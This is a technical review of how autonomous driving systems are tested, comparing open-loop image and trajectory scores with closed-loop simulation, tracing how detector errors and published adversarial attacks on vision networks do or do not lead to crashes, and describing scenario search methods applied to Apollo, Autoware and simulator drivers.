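In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated an earlier version of this experiment, which had used only Autumn and Chauffeur, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected that the image test lacked views from a drifting car, on which a network is most likely to go wrong, because PreScan's autopilot had stayed in its lane while recording the images.

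They also objected to averaging the steering error. Suppose a network drives for 27 seconds with an error of 1°, then steers 10° wrong for three seconds and leaves the road. Its mean error is (27 × 1 + 3 × 10) / 30 = 1.9°, which is low enough to pass.

For their own version they used Donkey Car, a radio-controlled model car with a matching simulator, and an 11-metre track. They trained new networks of the Autumn and Chauffeur designs until the car could drive around the track without leaving the road. Then they provoked failures by corrupting the camera images with noise, blur, fog and similar effects as the car drove. For each network they compared 18 of these failures with 18 failure-free scenarios, which all came from one lap with clean images. They used only the 63 images from each failed drive that were recorded in the three seconds before the car left the road. They took the correct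 steering angle for each image from the human's driving, using the most similar training image of the same part of the track.

With these changes, the image test and the closed-loop test agreed in 34 of 36 simulated scenarios for Autumn and in all 36 for Chauffeur. On the physical model car, they agreed in 83% of scenarios for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over the whole scenario, the image test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. These counts come from their table and differ slightly from the percentages in their text, but averaging hid a large share of the failures by either set of figures.

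The agreement therefore holds when the images come from just before the failure, they closely resemble images with known steering angles, and those angles are accurate. A tester can identify the images from just before the failure only after the car has driven off the road. An image test of this kind can help explain a failure, but testers can't use it to choose which networks to run in closed loop, because the images come from that run. The comparison was also an easy one, between badly corrupted images and clean ones.

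The replication improves the explanation by showing that the networks' errors were large in the last three seconds before the car reached the edge of the road, when the networks were tested on the images they had received while driving. Ul Haq's small errors and Stocco's large ones are compatible because they were measured with the car in different positions. Ross and Bagnell draw the same distinction in their result, where ε counts mistakes only in situations that the human reaches.

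Some large errors on recorded images did no harm. On the physical car, one network began to steer into a left bend a few images before the human driver had. This was a large error in the image test, but the car went round the bend well.

### From steering angles to planned paths

Current end-to-end models usually plan a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller carries it out. The traditional open-loop score for a plan is its displacement error, the average distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Guan and colleagues note that these scores often penalize valid alternatives, such as passing a parked van slightly later than the human did. They can also reward a plan that the car cannot carry out. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) explains that the points of a path may lie close to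 the human's and still be hard for the controller to follow.

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both displacement error and closed-loop driving performance for the same five models. They used the CARLA simulator to rebuild 800 traffic scenes from 15 junctions in Beijing, then trained every model on 400 of them and tested it on another 200. The other road users only repeated their recorded movements.

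| Model | Mean displacement error | Closed-loop success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% |

The open-loop test works here as a first filter. It would have eliminated TCP and AD-MLP, both of which drive poorly. AD-MLP plans only from the car's own past motion. The test does not work for choosing among the remaining three networks, since VAD has the smallest error but UniAD completes 12 percentage points more of the scenes. VAD also fails in almost two scenes out of three, which nobody could have guessed from its error of 0.89 metres.

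Newer open-loop benchmarks no longer ask how closely a plan matches the human's. NAVSIM takes a single recorded moment, gets a four-second plan from the model and works out what would happen if the car followed it while everyone else moved as recorded. Its score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Either one makes the whole score 0. The weighted average is higher for a safe time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C). Published scores are averages over many moments, multiplied by 100. The second version of NAVSIM adds a few more rules and a second plan, which starts from a view near the human driver's position four seconds later.

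In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts to the car. The two benchmarks ranked the eight models that had both scores very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). Displacement error did not predict driving score in the seven models compared. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14, and with so few models neither can be distinguished from zero.

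A correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from eight models of very different quality, and repeating the same closed-loop test can change a model's driving score by about five points. The rankings also differed among the better models. SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its cautious driving, which they say incurs Bench2Drive's penalties for going too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the scoring they used for these eight models excludes speed penalties from the driving score.

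A ranking of models does not show that any of them is good enough. DriveSuprim had the highest NAVSIM score of the eight models, 93.5, about a point below the recorded human drivers, but it completed 60% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

### Turning at a junction

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) separately tested one ordinary manoeuvre, turning at a junction. They collected 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which render photorealistic scenes reconstructed from real drives. They ran six published models, four of which had a score on the second version of NAVSIM. When those four planned a turn from a recorded moment on NAVSIM, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same four completed only 9% to 68% of the turns, even though a more lenient rule allowed crossing a lane marking or running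 a red light.

| Driver | NAVSIM score (second version) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The tested car failed most often by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with another vehicle in which the tested car was at fault.

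Gao and colleagues then looked for where the turns go wrong. On HUGSIM they ran every turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, heading or speed. For most models, between 23% and 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, the failing drives mostly looked like the successful ones, with headings within 2° of each other. Inside the junction, the car's heading drifted away in the failing drives and the model did not correct it.

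Two interventions support this account better than a correlation could. The first rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction, on turns that the model normally passes. The rotation alone made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Moving the car five centimetres sideways led to only one failure in 176 runs.

They also tried the reverse, on 71 turns that various models had failed. They rotated each plan, typically by less than 2°, to cancel the car's heading error before the controller received the plan. With this correction, 36 of the 71 turns succeeded. When they rotated the plans by the same angles but chose left or right at random, only three did. So small, uncorrected heading errors caused about half of these failures.

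The same experiments roughly measure Ross and Bagnell's distinction. When garage planned from positions on the human driver's path inside a junction, its plan left the allowed one-metre-wide corridor in 2% to 3% of the images. When it planned from positions it had reached by itself, its plan left the corridor in 12%. On straight roads the models mostly steered back, and garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR completed at least 87% of the straight stretches on Odyssey that were as long as a turn. The assumption that a mistake is never corrected is therefore much too pessimistic for a straight road but closer to the truth in the middle of a junction.

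If models fail because they have no practice in the situations their own mistakes lead to, training in those situations should help. In the usual method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the network drives, a teacher supplies the right path from wherever the car ends up, and these examples are added to the training data. Gao and colleagues applied it to the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane but isn't designed for turns at junctions. Training on recorded human driving raised its pass rate on turns in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and adding closed-loop training raised it to 76%, the highest of any model there. On NAVSIM the finished network scored 88.7, practically the same as garage and below the other three, so a developer choosing by NAVSIM score would have ranked it near the bottom.

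Some of the situations that models get into involve other drivers. SimLingo, a camera-based model, learned from an expert's drives in simulation. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that in closed loop SimLingo came much closer to collisions, measured by the time remaining before impact, than the expert did in the training data.

### When open-loop scores can stand in for driving

In *Lao Siji*, a second paper from the same university, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a larger comparison using complete scenes. They ran each model through 433 AlpaSim scenes and scored a scene zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route. DrivoR had the best score on the first version of NAVSIM, 93.7, but got a zero in 217 scenes. A model called garage scored 88.6 on NAVSIM and got 63 zeros.

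The competition's organizers had trained garage further in AlpaSim itself, so this result is weaker evidence against the open-loop test than it looks. DrivoR, WA-JEPA and AutoVLA had no such training, and their order by NAVSIM score matched their order by average AlpaSim score. The open-loop score seems to give some information about how similarly trained models compare, but to miss what closed-loop training adds.

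Waymo, which operates robotaxis, has stronger evidence in favour of open-loop scores. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), its researchers trained a series of models of one design with increasing amounts of computing. Open-loop errors fell along a regular curve, and so did failures in closed-loop simulation. Wang and colleagues give the curve for failures as

η(C) = a · C^b + K,

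where C is the amount of computing, b is negative and K is the level that more computing alone would not get below. Before counting failures, the researchers adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, so that a timid model would not look safe merely because it hung back. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

This is consistent with the junction results because Waymo's models differed mainly in scale, while DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage differ in design, training and how they produce a plan. A company that develops one design for years may be able to learn from its own records how much a better open-loop score improves driving in simulation. It would have to recheck that relationship after changing the design or training method, and it would still need closed-loop runs to determine whether the remaining failures are acceptable.

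Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator. Developers had trained five of the models in *LaWanle*, or reported results for them, on one of its three simulators. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Gao and colleagues found that flaws in the rendered images did not account for the failures they analysed. The turns were also possible to drive, since the recorded human drives passed at least 88% of them when replayed. But replaying a human drive does not use the images, so it cannot show whether they are good enough for a network.

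WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim. The two sets contain different turns, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the opinion of a developer who had only one of these simulators would depend heavily on which one it was, and the results don't show which simulator better predicts how the network would drive a real car.

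## Perception errors inside a complete driving system

The networks in the previous section steered the car themselves, so a wrong steering angle went almost straight to the wheels. In a modular system, a detector's output passes through tracking, prediction, planning and control before the brakes respond. Any of these programs can cancel a detection error or make it worse, so a count of the detector's errors poorly predicts how often the car will crash.

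### How a driving system absorbs errors

A tracker links the detections from successive images into one record for each object, with its position and speed. When the detector misses a pedestrian in one image, the tracker estimates her position from the earlier ones, so the planner keeps braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, explain that the tracker creates a record only after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. For Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, they use H = 4 and R = 6. At ten images per second, the tracker would drop a pedestrian after 0.6 seconds without a detection.

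H is meant to filter out false detections. A shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one image never gets a record, so the car doesn't brake for it. This also means that a real pedestrian has no record until the fourth image.

A second type of sensor can also fill gaps. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles, and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of obstacles. If heavy rain causes the misses in both, the overlap can be up to 10%. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that their attacks were spread fairly evenly between vehicles that combine sensor types and vehicles that don't. However, almost every attack on combined sensors required full access to the neural network, so the extra sensors may make an attack harder.

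Planners can tolerate some perception error. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed Apollo's perception software and gave its planner the simulator's own list of objects, with errors added. Random errors with standard deviations of up to 12% in distance and 1.5° in direction hardly changed how much room Apollo left a jaywalking pedestrian. They also made no difference when a pedestrian was standing in the road, but that was because Apollo failed that test even with a perfect list. Without the perfect list for comparison, a tester could have wrongly concluded that the planner tolerated the errors in that test.

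*DeepManeuver* (Von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) gives two reasons why one wrong steering command rarely matters: the steering can turn only so far before the next image arrives, and the network can then correct the error with a new command computed from that image.

### Two detectors that each find 90% of obstacles

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

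13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 metres.

If an obstacle first comes into view at 40 metres, the car can travel another 24 metres, which takes 1.7 seconds, before it has to brake. At ten images per second, the detector has 17 chances to find the obstacle.

Two detectors can each find the obstacle in 90% of images but miss it in different patterns. The random detector has a 10% chance of missing the obstacle in each image, regardless of whether it missed it in the previous one. The all-or-nothing detector finds the obstacle in every image of nine approaches and in none of the tenth, perhaps because that obstacle is an overturned lorry and the training data contained nothing like it. A component test that pools the images gives both detectors the same score.

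If one detection is enough to start the brakes, the random detector fails only when it misses 17 times in a row. The probability of that is 0.1¹⁷, which is negligible. With the all-or-nothing detector, the car hits the obstacle in 10% of approaches.

Real detectors are likely to fall somewhere in between, because whatever causes a miss in one image is often still there in the next. Suppose a run of misses lasts g images on average and is equally likely to end at each image. The probability of missing the obstacle in all n images is then

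P = (1 − d) · (1 − 1/g)^(n − 1),

where d is the detection rate. The first factor is the chance that the detector is already in a run of misses when the obstacle appears, and the second is the chance that the run outlasts the remaining images. With d = 90% and n = 17:

| Average run of misses | Approaches without a single detection |
|---|---|
| 1.1 images (random misses) | practically none |
| 5 images (half a second) | 0.3% |
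| 10 images (one second) | 1.9% |
| 20 images (two seconds) | 4.4% |
| The whole approach | 10% |

The tracker changes the result for the random detector. If the tracker waits for four consecutive detections, the chance that 17 images contain no such run is about 0.23%, or one approach in 440. If the computer and brakes together need another half second to respond, only 12 images remain and the chance rises to 1.7%, or about one approach in 60. The all-or-nothing detector still fails in 10% of approaches, because in those it never detects the obstacle, however much time it has.

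Small delays can also cause collisions. A car that brakes one image too late is 1.4 metres past the last point where it could have stopped in time, and it hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h.

### Gaps, lost histories and late braking

In one set of Piazzoni's experiments, Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light while an error model deleted that vehicle from the object list for stretches of time. The experimenters could vary the detection rate, which is the share of images in which the vehicle was detected, separately from the average length of the gaps. There were fewer collisions as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but raising it further made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

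In another set of simulations, the detector found a jaywalking pedestrian in every image, but the tracker sometimes lost her history and recorded her as a new object with no measured speed. When the probability of losing the history approached 50% per image, Apollo could no longer predict that she would walk into its path, and it did not brake. A component test that counts detections would have given this system a perfect score. Losing the history did less harm when Apollo was following a vehicle, because a vehicle straight ahead is in the way even if the planner has no measured speed for it.

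A gap in detection can also delay braking for longer than the gap itself lasts. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the distance to the vehicle ahead fell below a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the errors.

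Apollo's own perception software produces both kinds of miss in simulation. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), 11 of 1,200 runs ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or the wrong destination. In one of these runs, Apollo hit a deer it had never detected, much as the all-or-nothing detector would. In another, it detected a pedestrian in only 45% of the images over four seconds, and began detecting the pedestrian in every image only half a second before the collision.

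The direction of an error matters too. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with errors that overestimate an object's distance or speed, because all of them make a dangerous situation look safe. An average distance error does not show this, since two metres too far and two metres too near count equally.

### Stop signs that a detector misses

Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks that fool a detector also make the car do something wrong. They used stop signs printed with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide the sign from a DNN. They filmed the signs on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4 metres and calculated the detection rate for each of nine distance ranges. Then they deleted detections in the SVL simulator to match those rates, while a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and openpilot's speed controller drove the simulated car.

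Across five pairings of attack and detector, the detector missed the attacked stop sign in 5% to 71% of images. But at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the car never crossed the stop line if it also stopped for an ordinary sign at the same speed.

Distance explains more of this than the tracker's ability to bridge gaps between detections. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres away, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90% of images, so the tracker had a record of it in time. The misses were mostly farther away, where they did no harm.

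The 71% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over the nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, found no signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not. By the same average, it missed the ordinary sign in 66% of images. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points, which left little for the rest of the system to compensate for.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking. The table leaves out speeds at which the car also failed to stop for an ordinary sign.

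| Detector | Attack | Sign missed | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Earlier | 71% | 0% | – | – |
| YOLOv2 | Redesigned | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | Earlier | 53% | 0% | 0% | – |
| YOLOv3 | Redesigned | 70% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | Earlier | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | Redesigned | 62% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The earlier attack on YOLOv2 and the redesigned one on YOLOv3 have nearly the same component scores, 71% and 70%. The first caused no violations, but the second caused one in every run at 30 miles per hour. Ranking the two attacks by component score would put them in the wrong order.

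Each zero violation rate comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The zeros also depend on firm braking. At 35 miles per hour, the earlier attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, the same detector errors led to violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system.

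The attacks caused failures more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. An earlier attack with a printed T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned shirt in 82%. Wang and colleagues don't compare either shirt with ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened without the print.

### Disturbed images and altered billboards

Noise, fog and poor colour are more common than adversarial stop signs. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, applied 32 kinds of disturbance to camera images. For the component test, they used SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel as road, car and so on. Its score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. For the closed-loop test, the steering network DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five strengths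 of each disturbance in both the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. Without disturbance, it completed every road.

| Disturbance | SegFormer overlap (0.66 undisturbed) | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Higher saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
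| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

The table shows that the effect of a disturbance on one network is a poor guide to its effect on another. In the top row, SegFormer makes large errors and the car still drives well, but this doesn't show that the driving system absorbed those errors, because DAVE-2 was steering the car. To measure absorption, the testers would have needed DAVE-2's own steering errors on the same images.

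Results differed about as much between the two simulators as between the two networks. Snow stopped the car on 70% of runs in one simulator and 4% in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues had trained a separate DAVE-2 for each simulator, so the difference may come from the training, the simulated car or the roads. The types of failure also differed. With higher saturation, all 27 failures in Donkey Car were runs that exceeded the 200-second limit, and the car never left the road.

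One disturbance, zoom blur, was excluded because it took too long to compute. Donkey Car's simulator produces an image every 33 milliseconds, and computing the blur took 96 milliseconds. The car would have received its images late and might have crashed because of the delay rather than the blur.

Von Stein and colleagues tested DAVE-2 in another simulator, BeamNG, using altered roadside billboards meant to make the car leave the road. An existing method, DeepBillboard, designs such a billboard from images recorded on a normal drive. Its developers had reported a mean steering error of 8.8° in an open-loop test. In closed loop, its billboards made the car leave the road in an average of 26% of runs. The average was 47% for DeepManeuver, which accounts for how the car moves as it reacts. Von Stein and colleagues had to rebuild DeepBillboard because its published code did not run, so the gap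 of 20.7 percentage points may partly reflect their version of it.

In the previous section, drifting off the recorded path tended to make the car's errors larger. Here it often made them smaller, because the billboard no longer looked as it had in the recorded images, and the car steered back. Even on one straight road, the outcome depended on the direction. The billboards designed from recordings pushed the car off to the left in 3 of 1,500 runs and off to the right in 99%. Von Stein and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contained more right turns than left.

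An average steering error would have misled a tester here too. With DeepManeuver, the car went off the left side of the straight road in 21% to 30% of runs, but the mean steering error across all runs was slightly to the right because the cars that stayed on the road had drifted that way. Von Stein and colleagues had trained this DAVE-2 with just enough data to drive one track consistently, and they expect such attacks to work less well on a better network.

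### From altered input to vehicle failure

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues group the effects of attacks on a car's driving by the type of mistake the network makes. A wrong steering angle takes the car out of its lane and sometimes into a wall. Missing an object can lead to a collision, and detecting one that isn't there can cause sudden braking. If the network misreads a traffic light, the car may drive through it.

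Attacks can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an error expected to cause a particular vehicle failure, while in an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any error and sees what the car does. Wang's redesigned stop signs are closer to targeted attacks, and their results show how much the choice of error can matter.

The review excluded studies that tested only the network, so it does not show how often a driving system withstands an attack. It found a lack of research into why some attacks on a network do not cause the vehicle to fail. Most of the 21 studies were done in simulation, and only one reported a collision with a pedestrian.

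A small experiment with openpilot traces one such chain in detail. In *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) placed an altered patch on the road surface in the LGSVL simulator. Openpilot's network produces lane lines, a confidence in those lines and a predicted path. The planner combines them roughly as

desired path = w · (centre of the lane lines) + (1 − w) · (predicted path),

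where the weight w rises with the confidence. This is meant to absorb errors, since the car relies less on lane lines that the network is unsure of. As the car approached the patch, the confidence fell and the planner shifted its weight to the predicted path, which bent towards the opposite lane. The car strayed more than a metre and returned to its lane only after passing the patch.

The lane lines and the predicted path came from the same network and the same image, and both erred to the left. The weighting would have helped if they had failed separately. The later correction worked, but too late to avoid any oncoming vehicle.

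### Timing and correlation in the simulator

A component test on pooled images cannot distinguish the random detector from the all-or-nothing one, but testers can tell them apart by keeping the images in order and reporting the longest run of misses in each approach. A closed-loop test also shows which runs of misses are dangerous, but only if the simulator produces realistic errors.

Wang and colleagues took their detection rates from real video, but they deleted detections at random within each distance range. On a real approach, glare or an awkward viewing angle may hide the sign for a second at a time. Their simulation would scatter those misses, which makes them easy for a tracker to handle. Replaying the misses in the order they occurred in the video would have been a harder test.

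*PEM* (2023) uses an error model learned from Apollo's perception results on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The model includes how errors develop over time and how one object hiding another affects perception. But it only alters objects that exist, so it never produces a false detection, and the simulation would not reveal that a car often brakes hard for objects that aren't there.

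Testers can also render images and run the real detector on them, so that the sequences of misses and false detections come from the detector itself. These sequences also depend on the graphics. For example, if the simulator draws every lorry upright, the tests will not reveal that the detector cannot recognize an overturned one.

Simulations need to model delays with the same care. In the example above, half a second of delay multiplied the random detector's failures by seven. In *CoPEM* (2022), a pedestrian started walking when the car was less than 20 metres away, and late detection led to a collision in some of the 3,000 runs. At that distance, a few tenths of a second can determine whether the car hits the pedestrian. Yet the closed-loop test in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies each braking command in the same time step as the image that prompted it, so the car reacts with no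 processing delay. The paper reasonably presents its results as describing braking behaviour, not safety.

Correlation between misses has an even larger effect. Suppose a developer measures a 90% detection rate for the all-or-nothing detector, then simulates the 50 km/h approach with the four-image tracker and random misses in 10% of images. The simulated car brakes too late in 0.23% of approaches. The real car would brake too late in 10%, about 44 times as often, even if the simulator modelled the road, tyres and brakes perfectly.

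## Searching four open-source driving systems for failures

The experiments in the previous section disturbed what the car perceived. Testers can instead give the driving software correct object positions and make the traffic difficult. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,962 failures in 14,506 simulated tests of this kind on four open-source systems.

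Two of the four, Apollo 8.0 and Autoware.universe 1.0, are complete driving systems meant for real cars. The other two are the drivers built into the simulators Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3, which normally move background traffic, so their failures are weaker evidence about vehicles meant for real roads.

### Calculating the critical gap

The tests cover four situations: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a main road at a yield sign, and crossing at a traffic light. In most of them, the tested car has to wait for a gap and then go. Li and colleagues expected failures near the point where the car should switch from waiting to going, so they calculated that point.

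Take a merge onto a road with a limit of 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second). Another vehicle is approaching on the main road at that speed. The tested car can safely pull out if the other driver still has room to brake once it reaches the merging point:

gap ≥ 22.2 · t + B(22.2)

Here t is the time the tested car needs to reach the merging point, and B(v) is the distance a vehicle needs to stop from speed v. Under Apollo's acceleration and braking limits, a car travelling at 5 metres per second and 6.1 metres from the merging point reaches it in about 1.1 seconds. The critical gap is 22.2 × 1.1 + 59.5, or about 84 metres. The second condition is that the car must have enough room to stop behind a stationary vehicle just past the merge, which here is 7.6 metres.

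These conditions also rule out unfair tests, such as placing a wall five metres in front of a car at full speed, where the car would crash whatever its software did. In every test, the car starts far enough away to stop, so it has at least one safe option.

The testers varied both distances from 0 to 320 metres, first in steps of 40 metres and then in smaller steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going. They repeated this at several starting speeds. A monitoring program recorded collisions, software failures, cars that stopped halfway through a lane change, and violations of four rules, including one against stopping inside the junction.

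The finer steps exposed a failure when Apollo merged from a standstill. It waited if the other vehicle was 85 metres away and merged safely if it was 95 metres away. At 90 metres, with the road beyond the merge clear for at least 90 metres, it set off just as the other vehicle arrived and hit its side. All eight of Apollo's merging collisions happened at this distance, so the original 40-metre grid, which went from 80 to 120, would have missed them all.

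### How the four systems failed

The table gives the share of tests with any kind of failure, and the last column counts only collisions. The totals in the last two columns are sums of the published counts.

| System | Merging | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic light | All failures | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1% | 33% | 55% | 28% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Autoware | 18% | 0% | 39% | 17% | 23% | 8% |
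| Carla | 9% | 18% | 47% | 0% | 23% | 12% |
| LGSVL | 32% | 10% | 58% | 100% | 30% | 19% |

Apollo and LGSVL failed equally often overall, but LGSVL collided almost 40 times as often. Most of Apollo's failures were not collisions. Its software failed in 667 lane changes, mainly because it could not find a feasible manoeuvre once the car had started to change lanes. In another 212, the car stopped partway and blocked the vehicle behind. At yield signs, it often drove into the crossing and waited there.

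Apollo also misjudged traffic lights. In these tests, the side road gets a green light five seconds after the tested car's light turns yellow, and the crossing is 24 metres long. From a standstill, Apollo covers about 20 metres in five seconds. It set off anyway in all nine, while Autoware waited each time.

Autoware never changed lanes, which is why its 0% for lane changes looks like the best result in the table. At the speeds tested, its safety rule required a gap of about 313 metres behind the car, even if the car first slowed to a stop. Its steering angle while moving was also too shallow to get around the vehicle in front. A car that behaves this way would score well on a safety measure that ignores progress.

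Carla's driver had a different advantage in that it could brake much harder than ordinary tyres allow. It could stop from 5 metres per second in 0.8 metres, a deceleration of 15.6 metres per second squared. Li and colleagues acknowledge that results for a system with such unrealistic abilities are of limited value.

In about two thirds of the collisions, the other vehicle ran into the tested car. Counting these against the tested car is mostly reasonable, because it had pulled out or stopped in the path of a vehicle with priority. But software also drove the other vehicle, and sometimes it readily made way for the tested car. Apollo approached a merge at 15 metres per second and got through with a gap of 65 metres, although the calculated requirement was 103, because the other vehicle stopped for it. A distracted human driver might not have stopped, so some of the passed tests depend on the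 simulated traffic giving way.

The overall failure rate of 27% depends on how the testers chose their runs as well as on the software. They added runs wherever behaviour changed, so Apollo made 2,688 lane-change runs and Autoware, which always did the same thing, made only 381. The rate also doesn't estimate how often these systems fail in traffic, which would require knowing how common each situation is.

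### What the tests leave out for a car with neural networks

A connecting program read the positions of vehicles and the state of the lights from Carla and passed them to Apollo and Autoware, so the tests apparently did not use their perception networks. The failures concern the software that plans and carries out the vehicle's actions.

For a modular car with a DNN detector, such a failure is still informative, because a better detector wouldn't prevent it. A pass is much less informative, because the real car would have to make the same decision with a detector that reports objects late, in the wrong place or not at all. In this form, the method cannot test a camera-to-controls network, which has no object list for the testers to fill in.

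It also assumes that a car that can merge safely into a gap of 84 metres can merge into any larger one, so that a pass in the hardest case covers all the easier ones. A network need not satisfy this assumption, and Apollo breaks it even when given correct object positions. At 15 metres per second, Apollo merged into gaps of 65 to 80 metres in most tests, waited at 90 to 150 metres, and merged again at 160. This was overcautious rather than dangerous, but it means that a pass at one distance doesn't guarantee a pass at the next. In a system that works from images, the result could also change with the colour of the other vehicle or the angle of the sun.

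The testers also made the software more predictable, because otherwise a repeated test could have ended differently. They changed the order in which Autoware runs its programs, switched off Apollo's parallel processing and fixed the random settings of the other two systems. As a result, the tests would not reveal failures caused by one program running late.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should use AI only for perception and conventional methods for decisions. Their results only weakly support this, because the decision-making they tested was largely conventional and failed often, and they had no learned planner to compare it with.

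### Searching with a genetic algorithm

Unlike the critical-gap method, a search program doesn't need a formula for each situation. It runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a collision, changes the scenario and tries again. In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues built such a program and applied it to Apollo 3.5, an older version. The LGSVL simulator supplied camera images and lidar data, so Apollo's perception software was part of the test.

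AV-Fuzzer changes only what the other vehicles do. Each has a list of manoeuvres for successive moments. A manoeuvre can be following the lane, changing lanes, or speeding up or slowing down to a target speed between 0 and 41 metres per second.

1. It creates a set of scenarios with random manoeuvres, all of which start in a safe state.
2. It runs each scenario in the simulator with Apollo driving.
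3. Four times a second, it calculates the margin δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to brake comfortably to a stop. The lowest margin in the run determines the score.
4. It selects scenarios for the next round at random, with better odds for those in which the margin was small.
5. It changes them. A mutation replaces one manoeuvre with another, and a crossover swaps a vehicle between two scenarios. Then it returns to step 2.

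Suppose Apollo is driving at 15 metres per second and can brake comfortably at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 37.5 metres to stop. With a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead, the margin is 12.5 metres. If a mutation moves the obstacle to 30 metres, the margin falls to −7.5 metres. Apollo may still avoid it by braking hard or steering, but the lower margin leads the program to try more scenarios like this one.

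Two additions keep the search from wasting time. When a scenario comes close to a collision, AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search and tries many small variations of that scenario, at twice the usual mutation rate. When the scores stop improving, it restarts by generating 1,000 random candidates and, without running the simulator, picking those whose vehicle paths differ most from everything it has already tried.

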